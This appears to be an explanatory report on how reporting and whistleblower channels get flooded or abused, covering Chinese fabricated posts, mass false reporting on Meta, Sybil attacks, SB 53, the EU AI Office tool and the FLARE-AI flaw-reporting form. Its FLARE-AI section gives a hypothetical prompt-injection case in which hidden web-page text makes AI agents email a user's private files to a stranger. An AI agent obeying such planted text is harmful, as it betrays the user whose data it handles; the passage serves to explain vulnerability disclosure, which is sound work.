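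The posts came in bursts. One burst immediately followed riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang. The office sent an email at 5:30 p.m. describing the events as terrorism, and by 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development. This is good evidence that officials wanted to distract people. The largest burst, of more than 18,000 posts, is harder to interpret because it came at Qingming, an annual festival for honouring the dead. King and colleagues point out that protests have often taken place around Qingming, but ordinary holiday propaganda would look much the same.

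The researchers then looked for similar accounts in 100 other counties and found that 64% of those accounts' posts were cheerleading. To check that they had found the right people, they sent users private messages asking whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for this work. Of the suspected propagandists who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of those known from the leaked emails and 19% of other users. The close match between the first two groups supports the method, although only 6.5% of the people contacted answered.

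### From one district to 448 million posts

King and colleagues estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million posts in 2013. They scaled up from Zhanggong in three steps:

- The emails contained 30,215 posts from one year. They also mentioned 202 of the 1,031 accounts in Zhanggong that the researchers believed existed only for propaganda. Multiplying 30,215 by 1,031/202 gives about 154,000 posts for the district.
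- This is about 0.53 posts per internet user. At that rate, the surrounding province of Jiangxi would produce 10.65 million.
- Dividing the provincial total by Jiangxi's internet users and multiplying by China's 618 million gives 448 million.

The estimate is rough because it assumes that the rest of China resembles one district. The last two steps also use different numbers of internet users for Jiangxi, about 20 million and then 14.68 million. Applying Zhanggong's rate directly to the whole country would give about 328 million posts, which is still an enormous number.

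The volume does not show how well the operation worked. About 212 million of the estimated posts went to commercial sites, which carried some 80 billion posts a year, so roughly one post in 380 on those sites was fabricated. (The paper's figure of one in 178 appears to include posts on government sites.) A sudden burst could still crowd out news of a local protest, or readers could scroll past the posts. King and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how distracting the posts were.

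Volume is a better guide to harm in a reporting channel, because someone has to open each report before dismissing it. The Chinese posts also show that a flood can bury a message without contradicting it, so a filter for false statements would let through thousands of true but irrelevant ones.

### Fear, friction and flooding

Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, divides Chinese censorship into three methods:

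- **Fear** deters people from speaking by threatening punishment. In practice the government uses it mostly against prominent people, such as journalists and activists.
- **Friction** makes information harder to reach. People can get around China's blocks on foreign websites with a virtual private network (VPN), but only about 3% to 5% of urban residents said they used one.
- **Flooding** surrounds information with distracting material, so that finding it takes more effort.

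Roberts compares friction and flooding to a tax, because people can still get the information if they spend enough time or money. Both methods work partly because few people notice them. Roberts told Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction* that obvious censorship can draw attention to whatever the government is hiding. Roberts and a co-author believe that people downloaded millions of VPNs when China suddenly blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong.

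AI reporting channels can fail in the same ways. OpenAI's exit agreements relied on fear, and the company withdrew the terms once employees described them in public. A researcher who cannot find a company's reporting address faces friction and may give up. Nobody has threatened the researcher, so there is little for a journalist to expose, and the company may never learn that it lost a report.

### Complaints as a weapon

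Platforms ask users to report abuse, and some people use those reports to silence others. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) described a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other government critics to get them removed from Facebook. Its members used real and duplicate accounts to send hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints against their targets. Meta removed the network under a new policy against "mass reporting".

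Similar attacks have continued. MFRR's *Serbia* (2026), a statement from a European press freedom monitor, covers at least 12 attacks on the Instagram accounts of independent media between January 8 and 30. Two photojournalists lost their accounts after dozens of fake profiles reported them. Attackers also sent thousands of fake followers to a news outlet's account, and Meta's systems suspended the account for unusual activity. Meta restored all the accounts after the owners contacted its support team directly. SHARE Foundation's *Instagram Sabotage* reports that the Serbian digital rights group asked Meta for a permanent line of contact after a further wave of attacks.

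In Bangladesh, attackers have used copyright complaints against groups that collect evidence of human rights abuses during the country's 2024 uprising. Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists’ pages through false copyright claims* (2026) reports that in February Meta suspended one group's main page, which had about 547,000 followers. When the group contacted the people named in the complaints, they said they had not sent any, although the group does not own everything it posts and could have received genuine complaints. A second group lost two pages after eight to ten complaints.

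Five Bangladeshi journalists and activists lost their Facebook accounts on May 21 and 22, after strangers contacted them on Messenger. Dismislab's *Send. Unsent. Suspended* concludes that the strangers probably manipulated Meta's enforcement system, though Dismislab could not establish how Meta made its decisions. One journalist, Zyma Islam, lost access again in June after another message from the same profile. Meta did not answer Dismislab's questions.

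These attacks work when a platform imposes a penalty before anyone has properly checked the complaint. The accused then cannot post until an appeal succeeds, and the accuser risks little. A suspension of a few days can be enough if it covers a protest or an election. The attacker may need only a few complaints, so a system that looks only for sudden floods could miss the attack.

An AI company could create the same weakness if it automatically closed a researcher's account after a certain number of abuse reports. Someone could then file false reports to stop the researcher from testing its models. A safer process would have a person examine the evidence and hear from the researcher before closing the account, unless waiting would be dangerous. But this would also let people who really are abusing the models keep their access for longer.

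### One person posing as many

Several complaints are more convincing than one only if they come from different people. Suppose that one complaint in five is wrong and that people make their mistakes independently. Five complaints from different people would all be wrong about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). If one person repeated the same claim five times, all five complaints would be wrong 20% of the time.

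Posing as many people in this way is called a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proved how hard such attacks are to prevent in a computer network with no central authority to check identities. One computer could test whether the others are separate, for example by giving each a difficult puzzle to solve. But an attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can solve 100 puzzles and pass as 100 participants. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can use one computer for all of them and create any number of identities.

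Asking existing members to vouch for new ones does not solve the problem of false identities. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for them, an attacker who gets three false identities accepted can use them to admit any number of others. Douceur concluded that such a network could prevent the attack only if everyone had nearly equal resources and coordinated their tests, which is unrealistic in a large system.

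A company or regulator that runs a reporting channel is a central authority, so it can check that each sender is a different person or make each identity hard to obtain. If it does neither, it cannot safely assume that 1,000 accounts belong to 1,000 people.

### Defences and their costs

**Rate limits** cap the number of reports each sender can submit. They take little effort to run and rarely inconvenience honest people, but an attacker can evade them by opening more accounts. A daily cap on the whole channel would be worse, because an attacker could use it up and block everyone else's reports.

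**Deposits** make false reports cost money. The sender pays a deposit with each report and gets it back if the report was made in good faith. The industry campaign behind 8.5 million fake net neutrality comments had a budget of $4.2 million, which would have covered only 210,000 forfeited deposits of $20. But a deposit that a wealthy attacker can easily afford may stop an honest person with little money from reporting. The receiver should not keep forfeited deposits, because it would then profit from rejecting reports.

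**Reputation** rules favour senders with a good record, as GitHub's bug bounty does. Attackers can prepare for rules based on account age by creating accounts in advance. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 dormant Facebook accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably so that scammers could use them once they looked established. The accounts did so little that Meta had almost no behaviour to analyse. One clue was their unpronounceable Hindi names, which software had generated. A better name generator would avoid this mistake.

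The number of fake accounts a platform removes is a poor measure of how many remain. Meta told the UK Parliament that it acted on about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025 and found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. That percentage excludes the fake accounts Meta missed. In a separate filing, Meta estimated that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active users in that quarter.

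**Coordination detection** looks for signs that one group controls many accounts, such as shared devices or matching text. Meta used such signs to investigate a scam network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages, many of which ran on a small number of devices. The method requires data that honest senders may prefer not to give. It can also mistake honest cooperation for fraud, such as when ten colleagues discuss a danger and then report it from the same office. As with matching tips, a channel should group such reports instead of discarding them.

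**Personhood credentials** show that someone is a distinct person without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government office, checks a person's identity and gives them one digital credential. When the person sends a report, their phone produces a cryptographic proof that they hold a valid credential, along with a code that stays the same each time they use that channel. The channel's operators can tell when two reports come from the same person but cannot learn that person's name. Each channel receives a different code, so operators cannot track someone across channels by comparing records.

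Suppose a team can read five anonymous reports a week, chosen at random, and one week it receives one genuine report and 1,000 false ones from an attacker. The team has about a 0.5% chance of reading the genuine one. If each credential allowed one report a week and the attacker had recruited ten credential holders, there would be 11 reports and the chance would rise to about 45%.

Credentials depend heavily on the issuer. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that a central authority must ensure that each participant gets only one identity, and that Douceur offered no method for this. A corrupt issuer could give credentials to invented people, and a strict one could exclude people without identity papers. People can also sell or lend their credentials.

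### The EU's rules on trusted and abusive complainants

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some complainants priority and lets platforms temporarily ignore others. National regulators can name expert organisations as "trusted flaggers" for particular kinds of illegal content. Platforms must deal with trusted flaggers' notices first but still decide for themselves whether the content is illegal. The EU had more than 70 trusted flaggers by May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission seeks contributions on draft guidelines on trusted flaggers under DSA*.

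Government bodies can also apply for trusted flagger status, as *Article 22 Digital Services Act* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) explains. Giving a government's complaints priority is less dangerous if the platform has to check each one before acting. Under the Act, a platform must tell the regulator if a flagger sends a significant number of imprecise or poorly supported notices, and the regulator can suspend or withdraw the status. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026), published in May, cover how this should work.

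According to legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*, another rule requires platforms to warn anyone who frequently sends "manifestly unfounded" notices, then stop processing that sender's notices for a reasonable period. This protects people who make an occasional mistake. But someone who opens a new account for each false complaint may never appear to be a frequent sender, and a copyright claim in a stolen name can look valid until the platform contacts the real person. The Serbian and Bangladeshi cases do not show how well the rule works, because neither country is in the EU.

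There is little good evidence on whether these rules reduce abuse. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first standardised reports from eight large platforms, covering the second half of 2025. All eight had data quality problems, and some platforms' reports conflicted with their entries in the EU's public database of moderation decisions. *There is literally zero funding* (2026) finds that the database covers too little of the trusted flaggers' work for outsiders to evaluate it. Funding is also a problem, as the title suggests, and a flagger with few staff may have to choose between checking its notices carefully and sending more of them.

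### A whistleblower who files once

Many of these defences rely on senders returning or not minding being identified. A whistleblower may send only one report in a lifetime and may lose their job if their employer finds out who sent it.

| Defence | Suitable for a one-time anonymous report? |
|---|---|
| Rate limit | Yes, but a limit per internet address could block people who share an anonymity network such as Tor |
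| Deposit | No, because the payment could identify the sender |
| Reputation | No, because the sender has no record |
| Coordination detection | Only if it works without data that could identify the sender |
| Personhood credential | Yes, if many people hold one and the channel does not require it |

The employer should not issue the credential, because an employer that issues it could keep a list of everyone who asked for one. A credential that millions of people already use for other purposes would reveal much less. It still could not hide the identity of a whistleblower whose report contains facts that only three people know.

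A channel could also adapt the idea of trusted flaggers. An organisation with a record of careful work could check a whistleblower's identity and evidence in private, then submit the report under its own name. The channel would have a reason to read the report promptly without learning who the whistleblower was. It could also withdraw the organisation's priority if its reports proved unreliable. But the organisation could leak the whistleblower's name, and an underfunded one might turn people away. The channel should therefore reserve some reading time for anonymous reports that arrive directly.

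## Official whistleblower channels in California and the European Union

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to run an internal process for employees to report concerns anonymously, and it protects some employees who go to the state's Attorney General instead. The EU's AI Office receives reports directly through an online tool it launched in November 2025. The tool makes it easier for people to notice that their report has stalled, but EU law does not protect someone with a California employment contract if their employer finds out about the report.

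### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53's whistleblower section, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), protects "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this could cover only part of a safety team or everyone who works on information security, and a court may have to decide. Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often hire them to test models. An earlier version of the bill included contractors, but they were later removed, according to California State Assembly records. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

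A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- The company has violated SB 53, for example by ignoring its own published safety framework or making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.
- The company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

The danger must meet SB 53's threshold for catastrophe, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. As LawAI notes, a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, whereas New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

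Reporting a violation is usually easier, because the employee doesn't have to estimate how many people might die. LawAI also finds that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports one, whether or not they are "covered". But the protection then depends on what the company has promised, so employees at a company with a vague safety framework have fewer violations to report.

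The section protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators, so it would not cover conversations with METR like those at issue in OpenAI's October dismissals.

### The anonymous process inside the company

Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must let covered employees report anonymously. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

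If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person, but the law does not forbid the company from doing so. The exception covers only officers and directors, so a less senior manager could investigate a complaint about their own team.

LawAI also points out that an employee can use the internal process if they believe "in good faith" that something is wrong, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they also have reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the process properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes them.

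### Proving retaliation in court

Suppose a company fires a covered employee who wrote to the Attorney General a week earlier. The employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. Putting this burden on the company helps the employee a great deal, because the company usually holds most of the records.

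A court can also issue an order before the case ends if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. In deciding, it must consider whether the firing will discourage other employees from reporting. The order stays in force during an appeal, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees.

The fines are much weaker. LawAI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes. A lawsuit by the employee, which could lead to damages, is a more serious threat.

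### The AI Office's tool

People can use the EU tool if they have a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models or of other AI systems that the AI Office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as eligible. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, whistleblowers can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets them follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving their name.

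According to Pingen, the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and says within 14 whether it can handle the case. It then reports on its actions within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, advised on the policies of the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel. Its *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) says that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI says it cannot verify how well the protections work in practice.

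For the first eight months, people who reported violations of the AI Act relied mainly on confidentiality. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which bans retaliation, began to cover these reports on August 2, 2026, though some related reports, such as those about product safety or privacy, were already protected. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on the same day. It sent companies its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

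The directive makes the employer prove that a dismissal or other punishment had nothing to do with the report. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide to the directive that it also covers relatives and colleagues who might face retaliation. If the authorities do not respond properly within three months, or six in exceptional cases, the whistleblower can go public and generally keep their protection. SB 53 gives employees no similar right.

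Koivula and Koch also warn of gaps. Countries have written the directive into national law differently, and some may be slow to add the AI Act. It is also unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. That could exclude some concerns that safety researchers are best placed to notice.

The directive applies to working relationships governed by EU law. An employee in San Francisco can use the tool, but AIWI says the employee would not get EU protection from retaliation. SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among its protected recipients. California's general law protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency", but an employee would need a lawyer's advice on whether that includes an agency in Brussels.

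### One report in each channel

Suppose a security engineer at a large developer discovers that hundreds of staff accounts can copy the company's unreleased models, although its published framework says only a small team can. In California, the engineer could report that the company is not following its own framework. The same evidence would support a report in the EU, where inadequate cybersecurity can violate Article 55 of the AI Act.

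The table lists people who could stop the report, based on the rules and the steps that each channel would need.

| Channel | Who could stop the report | How | What the engineer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company process | Staff who receive reports | Call it out of scope or ignore it | A rejection, or no monthly update |
| Company process | Investigator | Accept the security team's denial | An update closing the case |
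| Company process | Person who prepares reports for the directors | Leave it out | Nothing |
| Company process | Officers and directors | Read it and do nothing | Updates that mention no action |
| California Attorney General | Hotline staff | Fail to record it or pass it on | Nothing |
| California Attorney General | Staff at the agency that gets the referral | Set it aside | Nothing |
| California Attorney General | State lawyers | Decide not to investigate | Perhaps nothing |
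| EU AI Office | People who run the software | Lose or block the submission | No confirmation after seven working days |
| EU AI Office | The three staff who receive reports | Call it out of scope or leave it unread | A rejection, or no decision after 14 working days |
| EU AI Office | Investigators | Close or delay the case | Feedback closing it, or none after three to six months |
| EU AI Office | Senior officials | Decide not to act against the company | Feedback that may not give the real reason |

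The software row matters because an outside company may run the system. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the name of a software firm, EQS Group, appears on the AI Office's public complaint form. If EQS Group supplies the whistleblower tool too, the company's administrators may also be able to interfere with reports.

Inside the company, the engineer can check whether the hundreds of accounts still have access, so a false update saying the company has fixed the problem would not fool them. Most whistleblowers, such as someone who reported an executive's private decision, could not check so easily.

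A report to the Attorney General is the hardest for the engineer to track. SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to reply by a deadline, update the person who reported, or offer anonymous reporting. LawAI says that the office must refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority and has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law. This example involves a violation, so the Attorney General could sue for a penalty of up to $1 million.

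The California Attorney General's Office has shown that it will act against a developer. In September, it announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had demanded information from OpenAI. In November, the state sued the company, alleging that it had tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

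There are no official figures yet on how many reports the Attorney General receives under SB 53 or what happens to them. The law requires an annual summary from January 1, 2027, but only of reports the office has reviewed. If the office received 100 reports and reviewed 30, the summary could describe those 30 without revealing that 70 were waiting. Reports from covered employees are exempt from public records requests, so journalists could not easily find the other 70. The AI Office's page on its tool also gives no figures for reports or outcomes. Both authorities could publish how many reports they received, opened and closed, and how long each step took, without identifying anyone.

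### What would limit a flood

Few people are entitled to use the company process, which should limit the number of reports. But the company has to exclude outsiders without learning which employee is writing. Requiring employees to log in with their work accounts may destroy their anonymity. A better option would be a credential from an outside issuer that proves someone is an employee without revealing which one.

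The California Attorney General's hotline predates SB 53 and is not only for AI workers, so a flood of complaints about other industries could delay AI reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) includes the triage of information about AI incidents among the choices California still has to make. New York's Attorney General opened a separate portal for AI workers in September 2026 (Laguerre, 2026, *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*). That should make their reports easier to find, though the portal can also be flooded.

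The AI Office sends members of the public to a different form, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*. Having a separate form should keep many ordinary complaints out of the whistleblowers' queue, and requiring complainants to give their names and contact details should discourage some false ones. However, the form does not accept complaints that a company has broken the rules for general-purpose models. Only businesses that build on such models can use the separate route for those complaints. A member of the public with a complaint about a model may therefore be tempted to pose as an insider and use the anonymous whistleblower tool.

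The tool's three staff members could fall behind quickly. Suppose each spends 30 hours a week reading reports and takes half an hour per report. Together they could read 180 a week, or about 500 in the 14 working days allowed for deciding whether the AI Office can handle a case. If 1,000 plausible reports arrived at once, they would miss that deadline for about half. The European Commission says the AI Office has more than 125 staff, so it could assign more people, but they would need clearance to see confidential reports.

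The flood could come from people who mean well. Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, reports that complaints to Ireland's privacy regulator surged when people began using AI to write them. The regulator asked people to "submit something short and to the point". A short first report would also suit the AI Office's tool, because staff could use the secure inbox to ask for details if the report looked serious. Those questions could also help staff spot false reports, since a real security engineer could probably say how the company manages its accounts, while an outsider would have to invent an answer.

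### What 30 whistleblower cases show

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what encourages people to report wrongdoing and what discourages them. It uses a random sample of 30 cases from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers spent about 90 to 180 minutes on each, using interviews, news coverage and academic sources.

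Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. This is a range because the sources were unclear in some cases. At least 20% were unjustly fired, and at least 13% received death threats.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation and half outside it. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. Beri and Baker note that an earlier study found the same shift, which makes it more believable. The shift suggests that an internal process like California's may receive many early warnings but cannot replace an outside recipient.

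Only four people (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. The lists contain famous cases, and someone who stays anonymous is less likely to become famous, so this figure does not show that few whistleblowers want anonymity. Some people also choose to be named because it makes retaliation easier to spot. An employee who reports anonymously and is then fired may have trouble proving that the company knew who sent the report.

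The sample also includes only people who succeeded in exposing wrongdoing, so it omits those who never spoke and those whose employers silenced them. The retaliation figure could be too high, because a punished whistleblower makes a better news story, or too low, because the most effective retaliation keeps a case from becoming public. Even without these biases, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

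Doubt that anyone would act on the report discouraged at least 40% of the whistleblowers, and fear of retaliation discouraged 43%. A channel that responds slowly may therefore deter later reporters even if it protects them well. The study examines how to attract reports but not how to process them, so it doesn't show how to avoid those delays.

### Paying for tips

Neither channel pays whistleblowers. Beri and Baker think an AI programme should, and point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties their tips lead to. Koivula and Koch report that the SEC's programme has led to more than $6.3 billion in penalties since 2010. This is good evidence that its tips are valuable, though some informants would have come forward without a reward.

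A reward could persuade an employee to risk a well-paid career, and in experiments, money generally makes people more likely to report. The evidence is mixed on whether rewards weaken moral motives. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 87% had a moral motive and only 27% a financial one, but few had used a process that offered a reward.

The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, or about one for every 530 tips. Tips that earned no award may still have been useful, since a useful tip does not always lead to a penalty. Cases can also take years, so many of the awards were probably for tips from earlier years. Someone still has to read every tip, and critics cited by Beri and Baker say that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people for this work, which is about 500 or more tips a year for each employee.

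Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm to compliance as long as few of them lead to punishment. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid fining innocent companies, but false tips also delay the handling of true ones, which may include urgent warnings about a dangerous model. AI has made plausible tips easier to write, so even a small chance of a large reward could attract many speculative ones. Removing the reward may not solve the problem, since reports to the curl project eventually rose above their earlier level after it stopped paying for them.

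Rewards in California would also be small compared with what an employee could lose. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so the SEC's percentages would give a whistleblower $100,000 to $300,000 for a violation that drew the maximum penalty. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. In the EU, the same percentages could pay far more, because fines for most violations of the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

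An AI regulator that wants to offer rewards should first hire enough people to read the tips. It could then pay only for evidence that leads to a penalty, as the SEC does. Speculative tips would rarely earn anything, though they would still take time to read.

### Information escrow

Some employees will report a problem only if someone else does too. With information escrow, a third party holds their report until a condition is met, such as a second person reporting the same problem.

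Koivula and Koch describe a version of this offered by Psst, a support organisation. Employees put encrypted information in a digital "Safe" and can ask to be contacted only if other people raise similar concerns. They can then get legal advice and decide together what to do.

Suppose five engineers notice the same danger, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it alone. There is about a 23% chance that at least one will. If escrow made each of them 30% likely to deposit a report, there would be about a 47% chance of getting the two reports needed for a match. But there would also be a 36% chance that only one person deposits a report, which would then stay in escrow while the danger continued. It would help to set a time limit, after which the third party asks that person whether to send the report to a regulator anyway.

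Escrow can also reduce flooding, because unmatched reports do not reach the regulator. An attacker could get around this by depositing two matching false reports. An employer could also deposit a false report to find out whether any of its staff had raised the same concern. The third party should therefore check privately that each depositor is a different, real employee, and should not reveal one depositor to another without their consent.

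A dated deposit could help an employee in a later dispute by showing that they raised a concern before the company began investigating them. But SB 53 does not list escrow services among its protected recipients, so the deposit itself may not be protected. The EU directive protects individuals who help a whistleblower, but it does not protect support organisations. An employee should get legal advice before depositing confidential documents.

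### The proposed federal law

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be the first US federal law written specifically to protect AI employees who report dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues, writing in August, considered the amendment the best chance of getting the protections to a vote. Congress had not passed either version by then.

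The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. The danger would not have to threaten more than 50 people, so the bill would cover many reports that SB 53 leaves out. The defence bill amendment would also protect contractors. Both versions would stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes into private arbitration, where the evidence might never become public.

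## A shared form for reporting flaws in AI models

When an outside researcher finds the same flaw in several companies' AI models, they normally have to report it to each company separately. FLARE-AI, an open-source website that launched on July 1, 2026, lets the researcher write one report and send it to all the companies.

### What existing forms ask for

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI after comparing 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three accept anonymous reports. Nine offer a way to publish reports, and eight have a process for coordinating with other organisations. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

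The forms range from seven fields (OpenAI's, on the bounty platform Bugcrowd) to 53 (MITRE's, for AI incidents). Many leave out details that engineers need. Most have a field for the model's name but no separate one for how the reporter accessed it, although a model may behave differently on its own website than inside another company's product. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to. Receivers said they need to know this when deciding what to handle first.

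### Short forms or detailed ones

Between June and August 2025, the designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers and 14 academics. They demonstrated early versions of the form and asked security researchers to test them by reporting real flaws they had previously found.

The researchers wanted a short form and warned that a long list of required fields would discourage people from reporting. The developers wanted enough detail to reproduce a flaw and send it to the right team. Some also asked for the reporter's country, because their legal duties depend on it.

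The form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, many of which appear only when relevant. Contact details and the steps for reproducing a flaw are optional, so the receiver may be unable to check a valid report. An overloaded channel could require reproduction steps only for security vulnerabilities, which would keep the form short for ordinary users reporting a harmful answer.

The consultation also led the designers to rename the "policy violations" section "potential policy violations". The original heading sounded like an admission that the reporter had broken the rules, which was a small deterrent to reporting.

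### From the first question to delivery

The form has eight steps. The first question is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If so, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and ends, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Two more questions sort the remaining reports into four types.

| Has the flaw already caused harm? | Could someone use it maliciously? | Type of report |
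|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Real-world incident |
| Yes | Yes | Security incident |
| No | Yes | Vulnerability |
| No | No | Hazard |

On the shared form, the reporter identifies the system, chooses the kinds of harm involved, describes the flaw and can attach evidence. Later questions depend on earlier answers, so someone reporting that a chatbot gave bad medical advice, for example, does not have to say what access an attacker would need.

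The website then produces a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that other software can read it. A developer's software could use the labels to send a privacy flaw straight to the privacy team. The developer should be more careful with the severity label, because the reporter chooses it, and curl's reporters nearly always claimed the highest level.

At the last step, the reporter can download the file without sending it to anyone, or choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and databases. The form preselects likely recipients.

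### A flaw in three companies' models

Suppose a researcher discovers that hidden text on a web page can make AI agents from companies A, B and C email a user's private files to a stranger. The researcher has tried it only on their own accounts, so it has harmed nobody, but an attacker could use it. This counts as a vulnerability on the form. The researcher names the three models, explains how to repeat the attack and says when they plan to publish. The form lists all three companies and CERT/CC as suggested recipients.

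The attack works in 18 of 20 attempts on A's agent, 12 of 20 on B's and 6 of 20 on C's. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March, covers this kind of attack only if it works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). If C had the same rule, it could reject a report that A and B accepted, so the researcher should give separate results for each model.

At launch, FLARE-AI was still a demo that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, so the researcher might have had to send the downloaded file to some of the companies directly. That would still be quicker than writing three reports. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations through their own forms could take a day or more.

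CERT/CC experts review reports from FLARE-AI and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also look for the same weakness in products that the reporter didn't test.

### Whether one company can still bury the report

Longpre and colleagues do not test their design against a recipient who wants to suppress a report, but the example suggests how it would perform. Suppose each company independently has a 20% chance of ignoring the report. The chance that all three ignore it is only 0.8% (0.2³), but the chance that at least one does is about 49% (1 − 0.8³). That company's customers would remain exposed even if the other two acted quickly, because the others cannot repair its model.

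Sending the report to several companies therefore makes the flaw hard to hide, but it does not make each company fix it. CERT/CC could follow up with C and disclose the flaw publicly after a deadline.

FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, so a thief or a compromised insider has less to take. But the website may also have no record to settle a dispute over what the researcher sent. The researcher should keep the downloaded file and ask each recipient to confirm receipt, since a failed delivery could otherwise look like a company ignoring the report.

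### One false report and several readers

Sending a report to several recipients also multiplies the time wasted if the report is false. If a made-up report goes to three developers, CERT/CC and two databases, and each spends two hours on it, it wastes 12 hours instead of two. Fifty such reports would waste 600 hours, while the sender would need only a few clicks to add the extra recipients.

During the consultation, security researchers warned that reports with slightly different prompts or outputs "could flood the system", and suggested software that compares meaning instead of looking for exact copies. The paper's list of major design changes does not include such a check. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that anonymity makes claims harder to verify and that, without proper access controls, people could abuse the delivery system. They do not describe a limit on reports per person or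 a way to verify a report before it goes out.

The website could send unverified reports to CERT/CC first. The 50 false reports would then take 100 hours of CERT/CC's time and none of anyone else's. But CERT/CC could then delay or bury any report on its own. To reduce that risk, the website could send a report to everyone if CERT/CC had not ruled on it within, say, five working days. A large enough flood would still make CERT/CC miss that deadline, and the false reports would go to everyone. The website would therefore also need to reduce the flood, perhaps with automated triage to group similar reports or personhood credentials to limit how many each person can send.

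There appears to be no publicly known case of anyone deliberately flooding an AI-specific reporting channel. This is only slightly reassuring, because many of these channels are new and a company that receives thousands of junk reports doesn't have to tell anyone. An accidental flood may be more likely. In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI safety organisation Humane Intelligence, says that projects like FLARE-AI may have to manage a flood of reports, many of them not serious.

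It is too early to know how well FLARE-AI would work in practice, because the paper draws its evidence from its consultation sessions and leaves the effects on reporting rates and triage to future research. In June, three members of the US House announced a bill that would require NIST to set standards for AI flaw reports and run a central database of them. NIST already cannot analyse every entry in its vulnerability database, so it would need more staff to do this well.

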